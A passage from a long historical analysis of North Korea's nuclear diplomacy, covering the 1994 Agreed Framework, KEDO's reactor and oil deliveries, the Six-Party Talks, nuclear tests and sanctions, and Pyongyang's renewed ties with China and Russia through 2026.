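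The Agreed Framework was not a treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. Gallucci told a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that lawyers had repeatedly corrected him for calling it an agreement (*KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework*, 1998). The main American guarantee came in a letter to Kim Jong Il, *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), in which Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. If those arrangements failed through no fault of North Korea, he would try to supply both from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". Nineteen days later the Republicans, many of whom thought the terms too generous, won control of both houses.

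### The terms and their order

The *Agreed Framework*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, set dates for the first steps and tied most later ones to progress on the reactors.

| When due | North Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freeze its graphite reactors and related plants, with the IAEA monitoring | |
| Within three months | Reduce barriers to trade and investment | Reduce barriers to trade and investment; begin oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
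| Within six months | | Make its best efforts to conclude a reactor supply contract |
| Once the contract was signed | Readmit routine inspectors to sites outside the freeze | |
| After much of the reactor project was built, but before key nuclear parts arrived | Comply fully with safeguards, including checks on past plutonium | |
| On completion (target 2003) | Finish dismantling the frozen plants | Provide two reactors of about 2,000 megawatts in all |
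| No date | Carry out the 1991 denuclearisation declaration; talk to South Korea | Give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons |
| As other issues were settled | Exchange liaison offices, then ambassadors | Exchange liaison offices, then ambassadors |

North Korea had to act first, but it could undo the freeze within weeks. It kept its reactors, its reprocessing plant and the 8,000 used fuel rods, which American technicians sealed in canisters. It could also keep its past plutonium production secret until most of the construction was complete. If Washington stopped delivering what it had promised, North Korea would still have the programme that had led the Americans to negotiate.

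Washington got an immediate halt to plutonium production. It also kept leverage over North Korea, which would receive no reactor core until inspectors had determined how much plutonium it had already made. In exchange, the Americans had to leave that question open for years, although the dispute over it had nearly caused a war in 1994.

This order left the hardest steps for both governments until the same late stage of construction. North Korea would have to disclose its past nuclear activities before it had a working reactor, and Congress would have to accept nuclear exports to a country still under American sanctions. Neither government had to take these steps in 1994, which made the deal easier to sign.

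A light-water reactor also produces plutonium, but the plutonium it makes in normal operation is less suitable for weapons. North Korea would have had to import the enriched fuel, which a supplier could withhold. Gallucci told the senators that the Americans had tried to offer coal-fired power stations instead, but North Korea insisted on modern nuclear technology. In March 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to supply the reactors and oil. According to KEDO's *Annual Report 2002* (2002), North Korea was to repay the cost of the reactors over twenty years without interest, starting three years after completion.

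### How much the oil was worth

Heavy fuel oil is the thick residue left after refineries remove the lighter fuels from crude oil, and it is burned in power stations and large boilers. A ton fills about 6.6 barrels, so 500,000 tons a year came to about 3.3 million barrels. North Korea's yearly crude imports had fallen by 11.8 million barrels between 1990 and 1994, and the fuel oil offset about 28 percent of that loss by volume.

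In practice the heavy fuel oil replaced much less. US Defense Department officials told the General Accounting Office that heavy fuel oil yields very little petrol, diesel or kerosene compared with crude (*Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 1999). It could not run the tractors and lorries that had stopped for lack of fuel, so it did little for the farms. It was still useful for generating electricity in a country short of power. A power station that turned a third of the oil's heat into electricity would generate a little under 2 billion kilowatt-hours from 500,000 tons, about a tenth of what North Korea produced in 1999.

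The 500,000 tons was an estimate of what one power station, at Sonbong in the north-east, would burn at full capacity. Sonbong ran at about 40 percent of capacity, so the two governments agreed to let six other plants use the oil as well. Even then North Korea could not always burn all the oil it received. KEDO reported that the country received about 560,000 tons in 2001 and used about 453,000, and that its storage tanks were almost full by the end of the year.

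The Framework allowed North Korea to use the oil only for heating and electricity. KEDO put meters in the power stations, but power cuts disabled the meters, and nobody monitored the oil in storage or on its way to the plants. State Department officials told the General Accounting Office that North Korea had perhaps used 5 percent of the oil for other purposes, and that they saw no clear evidence of larger diversions.

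### Who paid

In 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress he expected the American share to be $20 million to $30 million a year. The administration thought other governments would pay for the rest of the oil, but most gave little. KEDO began 1998 owing $47 million for oil it had already delivered. By then a year's supply cost $55 million to $65 million, and the administration had asked Congress for $35 million.

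The shipments were therefore often late. In some months KEDO sent nothing, and in October 1996 it sent more than a fifth of the year's total. That year was the only one up to 1998 in which the full 500,000 tons arrived by the October deadline. KEDO did not complete the 1998 quota until February 1999. Deliveries became more regular after oil prices fell and contributions rose, and by the end of 2001 KEDO had supplied about 3.1 million tons.

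In November 1997 North Korean officials told KEDO's director, Desaix Anderson, that some of their colleagues wanted to restart the nuclear programme because the other side was moving too slowly. The following spring North Korea began maintenance on its reprocessing plant, and its foreign ministry warned of "unpredictably serious" consequences. North Korea complained about sanctions and the pace of reactor construction as well as oil.

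KEDO lists these contributions from March 1995 to December 2001:

| Contributor | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 604.5 |
| United States | 310.9 |
| Japan | 292.6 |
| European Atomic Energy Community | 82.1 |
| 26 other governments | about 31 |

South Korea and Japan paid mainly for the reactors. The United States paid for oil and administration but not for the reactors. Gallucci recalled asking Congress for reactor money and failing to get it. The reactors were expected to cost $4.6 billion. According to Nuclear Engineering International, South Korea agreed in 1998 to pay 70 percent, and Japan agreed to pay 30 percent for two years and 22 percent after that, leaving others to cover the remaining 8 percent.

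### The reactors fall behind

KEDO and North Korea did not sign the supply contract until December 1995, eight months after the target date, because Pyongyang had objected to a South Korean design and Seoul would not pay for any other. KEDO broke ground in August 1997. Anderson told the senators in July 1998 that the reactors were ahead of schedule. That is hard to believe, since the main construction contract was still unsigned and the target completion date was 2003.

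North Korea caused some of the delay. In September 1996 one of its submarines ran aground in South Korea when it returned to pick up agents it had landed days earlier, and Seoul suspended its part in the project for months. In April 2000, during a dispute over pay, North Korea withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site, and KEDO's contractor brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan. Other delays had nothing to do with Pyongyang. South Korea had a financial crisis in 1997, the governments argued over their shares, and the company that had supplied turbines for the model plant in South Korea declined to take part.

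Workers finished levelling the site in August 2001 and poured the first concrete on 7 August 2002, a date recorded in KEDO's *News Archive*. By then few people expected a working reactor before about 2008.

38 North's *KEDO* (2021), an insider's account of the project, points out that North Korea needed an expensive new electricity grid to use the reactors' power. Without one, even a finished reactor might have stood idle. Congress also had to approve a nuclear cooperation agreement before the main components could be delivered, and the suppliers wanted insurance against liability for an accident.

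### Sanctions, a tunnel and a rocket

The two governments were supposed to reduce barriers to trade and investment by January 1995. Washington took a few steps that month, but Gallucci himself called them minimal. It left most sanctions in place until June 2000, and the two countries never opened liaison offices. American officials argued that the text linked better relations to progress on other issues, such as North Korea's missile sales. The text made that link for the exchange of ambassadors, but it set a separate three-month deadline for reducing the barriers to trade and investment.

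In August 1998 American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon. Two weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in an attempt to launch a satellite. The Framework did not mention missiles, but the launch weakened support for it. Japan suspended its cooperation with KEDO for several weeks. In *Recent Developments in North Korea*, the record of a congressional hearing, one member of Congress recalled backing the deal even when North Korea diverted oil to its army, but said the launch had changed matters.

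North Korea demanded $300 million to let American inspectors into the Kumchang-ri site. In March 1999 it agreed to admit them without that payment, while Washington promised more food aid. The inspectors found a large set of empty tunnels, unsuitable for either a reactor or a reprocessing plant. The tunnels were still empty when inspectors returned in May 2000. The visits removed one suspicion of cheating but could not show whether North Korea was hiding something elsewhere.

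### The talks of 2000

After the rocket launch, Clinton asked William Perry, a former defence secretary, to review American policy. In his report, published in October 1999 and quoted by Sigal, Perry recommended a "step-by-step and reciprocal" reduction of the pressures that North Korea found threatening. North Korea had already agreed to stop testing long-range missiles while talks continued, and Clinton had promised to ease sanctions in return.

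In June 2000 Kim Jong Il met Kim Dae-jung, South Korea's president, in the first summit between the leaders of the two Koreas. According to Kim Dae-jung's intelligence chief, Kim Jong Il said that American troops could stay in Korea as peacekeepers even after unification. In July Vladimir Putin visited Pyongyang and reported that Kim Jong Il had offered to give up his missile programme if other countries provided rockets to launch his satellites. American officials would not give him rockets but were willing to discuss launching the satellites abroad.

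In October 2000 Kim sent a senior general, Jo Myong Rok, to Washington, where the two governments declared that neither would have "hostile intent" towards the other. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright then went to Pyongyang. Negotiators could not settle how to verify a missile agreement or what to do about the missiles North Korea already had, and Clinton left office in January 2001 without making the visit Kim wanted.

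The administration also had doubts about the reactors. The Congressional Research Service (2001) cited press reports that the administration had discussed replacing one of them with a conventional power station. Neither that idea nor the missile talks had produced an agreement when George W. Bush became president.

### What the freeze prevented

The IAEA began monitoring five facilities in late November 1994, according to the General Accounting Office's *IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998). Two were unfinished reactors, designed to produce 50 and 200 megawatts of electricity. No one has found evidence that North Korea broke the freeze at these sites before December 2002.

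In July 1998 Gallucci told the senators he thought the frozen facilities would by then have made enough plutonium for about ten weapons, and that the two larger reactors could have been producing enough for 25 or 30. The second figure seems to be annual, because it is close to the CIA's November 2002 estimate to Congress that the two reactors would generate about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year once finished.

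The highest estimates of how much plutonium the freeze kept from North Korea assume that it could have finished both large reactors during a famine, which is doubtful. A more cautious calculation counts only the small reactor, which at 6 kilograms a year would have made about 48 kilograms between the start of 1995 and the end of 2002. The stored rods held another 25 to 30 kilograms, which North Korea left unprocessed. The total is at least 73 kilograms, or nine times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as significant. The freeze also ruined the unfinished reactors, which decayed for eight years and never ran.

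### Three months in late 2002

Bush and many of his advisers distrusted the Framework. In January 2002 he named North Korea, with Iran and Iraq, as part of an "axis of evil". His officials wanted the safeguards checks to start early. The IAEA expected to need three or four years to verify the country's past production, so waiting until the main components were ready would delay the reactors further. North Korea replied, correctly, that the Framework did not yet require the checks.

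On 3 October 2002 Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly arrived in Pyongyang. He was the first senior American to negotiate there since Bush took office, according to a Center for American Progress account. Kelly told the North Koreans that American intelligence had discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Kang Sok Ju answered the next day, and the Americans took his reply as an admission. North Korea later said Kang had only claimed a right to such weapons. Neither side has published a full transcript.

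Events then moved quickly:

- On 16 October the White House made the charge public and said North Korea was in "material breach" of its commitments.
- On 14 November KEDO's board, under American pressure, decided to stop the oil from December.
- On 12 December North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze. It removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and made the inspectors leave by the end of the month.
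- On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

North Korea claimed that its withdrawal took effect a day later, because it had served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993. The treaty's members have never formally settled whether this was allowed. The small reactor was running again by February, and in April North Korea said it had nearly finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

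The reactor project ended more slowly. KEDO suspended construction in late 2003, and the last workers sailed home in January 2006. That May, KEDO cancelled the project, blaming North Korea's continued failure to meet its obligations under the supply agreement. *KEDO funding* (Rwendland, 2007), a chart drawn from KEDO's accounts, puts total contributions by 2005 at $2.5 billion. South Korea's government was left paying an average of 74.2 billion won a year in interest over twelve years on the money it had borrowed, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*.

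### The evidence on enrichment

Highly enriched uranium, like plutonium, can fuel a bomb. Enrichment plants usually spin uranium as a gas in centrifuges. A centrifuge plant gives off little heat and can fit into an ordinary building, so satellites are much less likely to find one than a reactor or a reprocessing plant.

There is good evidence that North Korea was acquiring centrifuges. Sigal records that British intelligence told South Korea in 1999 about Pakistani help with enrichment, and that South Korea raised the matter with Pakistan the following year. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's former military ruler, wrote in 2006 that the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had supplied nearly two dozen centrifuges. Khan said in 2008 that a shipment had left on a North Korean plane with the Pakistani army's full knowledge. Both men had reason to blame each other, but they agreed that the equipment had gone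 to North Korea.

Two dozen centrifuges are too few to produce the uranium for a bomb. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in a year takes roughly a thousand of the better Pakistani type, so these machines were probably models to copy. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. In 2007 an American intelligence official said the agencies had only moderate confidence that a programme on that scale existed. North Korea showed visitors a centrifuge plant in 2010. This proved that it could enrich uranium by then, but did not establish how far the programme had got in 2002.

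Enrichment also breached the Framework, although the text did not mention it. North Korea had promised to carry out the 1991 declaration, which banned enrichment plants, and to remain in the NPT, which required it to declare nuclear material. The freeze itself covered only the graphite reactors and related plants, as North Korea's defenders point out, but North Korea had agreed to the other clauses too.

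### Cheating, broken promises or a deal on paper

Those who blame North Korea point out that its dealings with Khan began in the late 1990s, long before Bush called the country evil. By then Washington had eased few sanctions, but most of the promised oil had arrived, though late, and KEDO was preparing the reactor site. A government that meant to give up nuclear weapons would have had little reason to buy centrifuges in secret. North Korea may have bought them because it feared that the Americans would not deliver, but it hid the purchases instead of using them to bargain.

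In 38 North, a former KEDO insider blames Washington for the project's end, arguing that the Bush administration "pushed it off a cliff" and that it did not fail on its own. In this account, the North Koreans were difficult but could be dealt with, and Kim Jong Il valued the reactors as visible proof that America meant to change the relationship. The argument explains the end of the project better than its beginning. The sanctions, the unpaid oil bills and most of the delay date from the Clinton years, when the administration supported the deal but Congress would not pay much for it.

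A third view is that neither side expected to carry out the agreement in full. Some American officials later said they had assumed North Korea would collapse before the reactors were ready. North Korea kept everything it needed to resume making plutonium. Soon after the October 2002 announcement, Hayes argued in *The Agreed Framework is Dead* that the Framework had been dead for some time and that, short of war, the two countries would eventually have to create another. In *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, Pollack (2003) instead stresses how suddenly both governments abandoned the Framework after almost a decade of laborious diplomacy.

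The record fits a mixture of these views. North Korea kept the freeze and the United States eventually delivered the oil, commitments that required little or were easy to check. Both governments fell short on the commitments that would have changed their relationship. North Korea's secret purchases were the more serious violation because they undermined the purpose of the deal, whereas late oil and continuing sanctions only made it less attractive. But the United States was mainly responsible for the decision to stop the oil, which gave North Korea its reason to end the freeze.

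### Hecker's missed chance

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, regards October 2002 as the most important missed chance. His book *Hinge Points* identifies at least six moments, the first in October 2002, when a different American decision might have led to a much better outcome. According to the summary of his case in Stanford University Press' *Table of Contents for Hinge Points*, Washington responded to a covert enrichment programme by ending the deal that restrained plutonium production, which allowed North Korea to restart the plants that could give it a bomb soonest.

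The argument depends on timing, because enriched uranium was probably years away while the plutonium in the stored rods was months away. Berggruen Institute's *We are teetering on the edge of a hinge point* adds that in October 2002 North Korea had no nuclear weapons and less than a few kilograms of plutonium. American intelligence had estimated that it might have enough for one or two bombs, but even that was much less than the rods contained. Hecker particularly blames John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023). Bolton wrote in his memoir that the enrichment intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the Framework.

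According to the Arms Control Association's review of *Hinge Points*, Hecker assumes that North Korea always followed two tracks, developing weapons for security while remaining willing to trade them for economic and security gains. Sigal, in a sympathetic review of *Hinge Points*, adds that Pyongyang also wanted better relations with Washington as a hedge against Chinese domination. Critics can use this assumption against Hecker by arguing that if North Korea developed weapons even while it was negotiating, it would probably have kept secretly enriching uranium during the freeze, and continued oil shipments would have rewarded it for doing so.

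The Framework was also approaching its hardest stage. Within a few years, North Korea would have had to let inspectors establish how much plutonium it had made, and Congress would have had to approve the exports. Either could have refused. The insider who wrote for 38 North wanted KEDO to survive, but concedes that nobody can know whether further progress on the reactors would have slowed or stopped the weapons programme.

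These objections weaken the claim that North Korea would have disarmed, but not Hecker's narrower point about plutonium. Washington could have kept supplying the oil, which cost less than $100 million a year, and confronted Pyongyang over enrichment while the rods stayed under seal. Instead, it gave up a restraint that inspectors could verify and had nothing ready to replace it. North Korea still chose to restart the reactor and expel the inspectors, and the loss of the oil did not force it to reprocess the rods. It used plutonium from Yongbyon in its first nuclear test, in October 2006.

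## A nuclear arsenal and the return of both patrons, 2003–2026

For several years after it left the NPT in January 2003, North Korea still offered to trade away its plutonium programme. In August 2003 China hosted talks in Beijing with North Korea, the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia. These Six-Party Talks produced one working deal, in 2007, and ended in December 2008. North Korea then built an arsenal that Kim Jong Un calls irreversible. China and Russia were still voting to punish North Korea for it in 2017, but both now support the country again.

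### Fuel for disablement

On 19 September 2005 the six governments issued a joint statement. North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT, the United States declared that it had no intention of attacking North Korea, and the other five agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". The next day North Korea announced that it would not dismantle anything until it had the reactor, but the United States wanted it to disarm first.

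A dispute over money then stopped the talks. The US Treasury had just accused a Macau bank, Banco Delta Asia, of laundering money for North Korea. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere began to refuse North Korean business. North Korea stayed away from the talks, and on 9 October 2006 it tested its first bomb. Five days later China and Russia joined a unanimous Security Council vote for sanctions. But by February 2007 the Bush administration, which had stopped oil shipments in 2002, was offering them again, and it arranged the return of the $25 million.

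Under the agreement of February 2007, North Korea would get 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil for shutting down Yongbyon and readmitting inspectors, and another 950,000 tons, or aid of equal value, for declaring all its nuclear programmes and disabling the plants. Disabling them meant removing enough equipment that restarting them would take many months. North Korea shut the reactor in July 2007, and in June 2008 it blew up the cooling tower in front of foreign television crews. That October the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

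The deal failed over verification. The Americans wanted inspectors to take samples, the method that had exposed North Korea's false declaration in 1992, and in December 2008 North Korea refused to agree to this in writing. It had received roughly three-quarters of the promised fuel and aid. Japan had contributed none because North Korea had not accounted for Japanese citizens its agents had kidnapped. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket. After the Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors, who have not returned.

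The oil secured a useful pause, since the reactor did not run again until 2013. But North Korea had left uranium enrichment out of its declaration, and in 2010 it showed American visitors a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, the same site as the reactor.

### Six tests and the sanctions of 2016–17

North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, all underground at Punggye-ri in the north-east. The magnitudes below are from the US Geological Survey. The yield estimates are rough because they depend on the depth of the explosion and the surrounding rock.

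| Date | Magnitude | Approximate yield (kilotons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.3 | Under 1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.7 | 2–5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 5.1 | About 10 |
| 6 January 2016 | 5.1 | About 10 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.3 | 15–25 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.3 | 100–250 |

North Korea said the device it tested in January 2016 was a hydrogen bomb, but the explosion was small enough to make that doubtful. The device it tested in September 2017 probably was one. That November it tested a missile that could reach all of the United States, at least with a light warhead.

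Kim Jong Un ordered the last four tests. He had succeeded his father, Kim Jong Il, in December 2011. Two months later he agreed to suspend tests and enrichment at Yongbyon in return for 240,000 tons of American food aid, but the deal broke down within weeks, when he announced a satellite launch. In 2012 he had the constitution amended to include a description of the country as a nuclear state, and in March 2013 his party adopted a policy of building nuclear weapons and the economy at the same time.

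The tests damaged Kim Jong Un's relations with China, which worried that the tests gave the United States a reason to station more forces and missile defences nearby. Xi Jinping, who became China's leader in late 2012, did not meet Kim for more than five years. In 2014 Xi visited Seoul, though he had not yet visited Pyongyang as leader.

In 2016 and 2017 China and Russia voted for every new round of UN sanctions. The Security Council banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and told other countries to send North Korean workers home. North Korea's exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018.

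The Council was less strict about oil because China resisted an American proposal to cut off the supply. It limited North Korea's imports to 4 million barrels of crude and 500,000 barrels of refined products a year. The crude limit was less than a quarter of what the country imported in 1990, but well above what it imported in 1999.

### From Hanoi to the law of 2022

At the end of 2017 Kim declared his nuclear force complete and turned to diplomacy. In June 2018 he met President Donald Trump in Singapore, the first meeting between leaders of the two countries, and promised to work towards the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", a phrase neither government defined. When they met again in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump wanted him to give up plants elsewhere as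 well, and the summit ended early without an agreement.

Kim's offer was substantial, since Yongbyon was his only known source of plutonium. But he would have kept his warheads, his missiles and at least one other enrichment plant, while the United States would have given up most of its economic pressure. North Korea has not publicly offered to trade away a nuclear plant since.

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on the use of nuclear weapons. The law allows North Korea to strike first if it judges that an attack on its leaders or most important military sites is imminent, and requires an automatic strike if an enemy endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Kim told the parliament that there would be no more bargaining over the weapons. He controls the parliament and could have the law repealed quickly, so his later spending on new enrichment plants is stronger evidence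 that the arsenal is permanent.

### The arsenal in 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that North Korea had 60 nuclear warheads in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier and 30 more than in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). The newspaper also reports that the country has enough fissile material for up to 90 warheads in total. DW reports the same estimate as material for "at least 30 more", which would make 90 the minimum. Either way, the arsenal is a small part of the world total for that month, which *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts at about 12,187 warheads. In April 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke more cautiously of "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026).

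Most new fissile material now comes from uranium enrichment. On 3 June 2026 Kim visited a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Construction had begun only in December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. The IAEA matched North Korean photographs of the visit with satellite images and concluded in August that the two-storey building could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. The agency also found that an annex to the enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had begun operating, ExchangeMonitor (2026) reported.

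VERTIC, a British organisation that studies treaty verification, has estimated that these plants have a total capacity of 90,900 separative work units (the unit of enrichment effort) a year. The estimate appears in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That capacity would be enough to produce about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, or enough for 15 bombs at 25 kg each.

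The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the latest reprocessing campaign yielded 4 to 6 kg of plutonium, about enough for one nuclear weapon.

The uranium figure is what the plants could produce at full capacity, and nobody outside North Korea knows whether they run at that level. During his June visit, Kim said that capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Kim vows 'exponential' boost in nuclear forces* (2026). He has reasons to exaggerate, but satellite images broadly support his claim. Even the number of enrichment sites is uncertain. Hürriyet lists three, while a South Korean minister said in 2025 that there were four.

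### Chinese goods on credit

After 2017 China enforced the ban on North Korean exports fairly strictly but kept selling to North Korea. As a result, North Korea ran a trade deficit with China of about $2 billion in 2018 and a larger one in 2019, several times the deficits of the famine years. It is unclear how North Korea paid. Chinese credit and unrecorded aid probably covered part of the cost, and workers abroad sent home some hard currency. North Korean hackers also steal enough to matter to an economy this small. The FBI blamed them for the theft of $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

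Kim closed the border in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and trade almost stopped. It has since recovered, with Chinese customs recording $2.18 billion of trade in 2024, more than four-fifths of it Chinese exports, and roughly a quarter more in 2025. China now accounts for about 98 percent of North Korea's recorded trade, partly because Japan banned North Korean imports after the first nuclear test and South Korea closed a joint industrial zone at Kaesong, just north of the inter-Korean border, in 2016.

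Xi's political attitude changed in March 2018. He received Kim in Beijing less than three weeks after Trump agreed to meet Kim, and Xi and Kim met five times in fifteen months. In May 2022, after North Korea resumed testing long-range missiles, China and Russia vetoed new UN sanctions against it for the first time.

### Russian oil for shells and soldiers

Until it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia had less to do with North Korea than China did. Russia had written off nine-tenths of North Korea's roughly $11 billion debt in the 2012 settlement, but little business followed. In July 2022, as a favour to Moscow, North Korea recognised the two "people's republics" that Russia had sponsored in eastern Ukraine. In 1990 it had threatened to recognise breakaway republics to hurt Moscow.

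Above all, Russia needed ammunition from North Korea. Its army was firing shells faster than its factories could make them, and North Korea had huge stocks in Soviet calibres. Deliveries began in the second half of 2023. By the summer of 2025, South Korean military intelligence estimated that North Korea had sent about 28,000 containers, enough to hold 12 million shells. In October 2024 North Korea also began sending troops, first about 11,000 and later several thousand more, who fought Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region and suffered heavy losses.

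On 19 June 2024 President Vladimir Putin and Kim signed a treaty in Pyongyang. Under the treaty, if either country is invaded and finds itself at war, the other must provide military and other assistance "with all means in its possession without delay". This restored the kind of promise that Yeltsin had disowned in 1992. The treaty refers to each country's laws and to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which leaves Russia some room to decide whether the promise applies, much as Kunadze had insisted in 1993.

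Russia has paid partly in oil. In 2024 it delivered more than a million barrels of refined products, at least twice what the UN allows North Korea to import from all countries in a year. It has also supplied air-defence equipment. Official trade figures show almost none of this. Russia reported only $34 million of trade with North Korea for 2023, the year the shell shipments began. North Korea publishes almost no statistics, but South Korea's central bank estimates that its economy grew by 3.1 percent in 2023 and 3.7 percent in 2024, the fastest rate since 2016. The bank links part of the growth to Russian demand.

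Moscow has also given political help. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that reported on sanctions violations, while China abstained. That September Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called North Korea's denuclearisation a "closed issue". Russia had voted for the sanctions it was now breaking, but in 2019 and 2021 it and China had circulated draft resolutions to lift some of them, including the bans on seafood and textile exports. The Security Council adopted neither draft.

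### The summits of 2026

China has gone almost as far by staying silent about North Korea's nuclear weapons. Xi spent two days in Pyongyang in June 2026, less than a week after Kim showed off the new enrichment plant. State media in both countries published thousands of words about the visit without mentioning nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *Chinese President Xi's silence on nuclear arms is a gift* (2026). Chen (2026) explains in *Has Beijing given up on a nuclear weapon-free Korean peninsula?* that Beijing is playing the subject down because pressure would probably only worsen relations.

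In November Trump tried to meet Kim again. He was due in Shenzhen, in southern China, for a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, and on 16 November he said he might see Kim there together with Xi and Putin. North Korea had not been invited to the summit. Ha (2026), in *Korean Peninsula Update, November 18, 2026*, thinks North Korea used the days beforehand to restate its nuclear position to Beijing and Moscow. Trump left China without seeing Kim.

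On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way summit between their countries. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The three leaders also discussed the Korean peninsula, according to Reddy's *Trump, Xi and Putin discuss North Korea, nuclear risks* (2026).

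Kim answered indirectly on 25 November by touring two factories that make nuclear material, one of them new, and calling for more weapons. *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*, an Associated Press report (Kim and Kim, 2026), describes photographs of him walking between dense rows of what looked like centrifuges. Kim called the growth of the arsenal "an irreversible reality" and said North Korea urgently needed to deploy low-yield battlefield weapons against the South. He had previously said he could return to talks if the United States dropped its "hostile policy" and respected North Korea's status as a nuclear state. Trump told the New York Post that Kim had not ignored him and that it had simply been a busy two days.

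Six days after the factory tour, Kim arrived in Beijing for the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader since 1982. Xi gave him a 21-gun salute and told him that China's support would "remain unchanged". They discussed trade, tourism and infrastructure across the border, according to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026). Again, neither government's account mentioned nuclear weapons. *Kim Jong Un returns to North Korea after four-day state visit* (Zwirko, 2026) reported that Kim also toured the port of Tianjin and a dairy factory before his train crossed back into North Korea on 4 December.

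South Korean officials worry that Kim may want Beijing's help in getting the United States to accept him as the leader of a nuclear-armed state. Xi could raise the issue with Trump, whom he is expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, according to Yonhap's *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026).

### Weapons or rivalry?

Nuclear weapons probably did not win North Korea its patrons back. In 2016 and 2017, Kim tested his most powerful bombs and his first intercontinental missiles, and he lost Chinese and Russian support because of it. Both countries voted in those years for the harshest sanctions on North Korea they had ever accepted.

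Russia renewed its support for North Korea because of the war in Ukraine. It wanted shells and soldiers, which North Korea had possessed for decades, and North Korea would have been just as useful to it without nuclear weapons. The war also ruined Russia's relations with the West, so Moscow no longer had much reason to enforce sanctions on North Korea for Washington's benefit.

The weapons did more to change China's policy, mostly through their effect on the United States. Kim's missile tests helped make Trump want a meeting, and Xi, who had avoided Kim for years, invited him once that meeting was expected. But China was also entering a trade war with the United States in 2018, and a friendly North Korea is more useful to China when China expects a long contest with the United States. Deng had made the same argument in 1990, before North Korea had nuclear weapons.

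Renewed rivalry among the great powers explains the patrons' return better than the arsenal does. The strongest argument for the arsenal's role is that it may have made it safer for Kim to arm Russia against Ukraine, because nobody would attack North Korea in return. But his grandfather's artillery within range of Seoul was already enough to make Washington hesitate in 1994, and Ukraine's supporters have shown no wish to open a second front in Korea. The arsenal does affect the terms of the patrons' support. China and Russia once asked Kim to give it up in exchange for good relations, but they have stopped asking.

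*In China, Kim Jong Un showed he can strengthen ties* (O'Carroll, 2026) credits Kim with keeping Russia and China close while he speeds up the nuclear programme. His position resembles his grandfather's in the 1960s, when Moscow and Beijing competed for North Korea's support, but the two are now partners whose main opponent is the United States, and they compete for North Korea only mildly. Yonhap says Beijing is trying to cement its ties with a neighbour that has moved closer to Russia, and the ceremony in Beijing was probably part of that effort. It is less clear what China gains. *What Kim's state visit reveals about China's evolving priorities on North Korea* (CNA, 2026) cites analysts who say that closer ties do not necessarily give Beijing more leverage over Kim.

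Kim would lose the most if the three powers at Shenzhen reached a real understanding, because his patrons would then need him less. The Shenzhen declaration was too vague to amount to one, and in Beijing Kim congratulated Xi on hosting the meeting.

Weathersby, who has traced North Korea's dealings with Moscow back to the 1940s, warns that mistrust underlies the new alliance with Russia. North Korean leaders have good reason for it, since Stalin was ready to give up their state in 1950 and Gorbachev sold recognition to the South in 1990. Russia will also need fewer North Korean shells when the war in Ukraine ends, whatever the 2024 treaty promises. Kim seems to be allowing for this. Less than two and a half years after signing the treaty with Putin, he told Xi that relations with China were his "foremost strategic undertaking" in foreign policy.

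## Why North Korea built the bomb and what it gained

Scholars explain North Korea's nuclear weapons in three main ways. Some think Kim Il Sung sought the weapons because Moscow and Beijing had abandoned him and he feared an attack. Others think he wanted something to trade for aid and American recognition. Still others think he had intended to build a bomb since the 1960s, so the loss of his patrons changed little.

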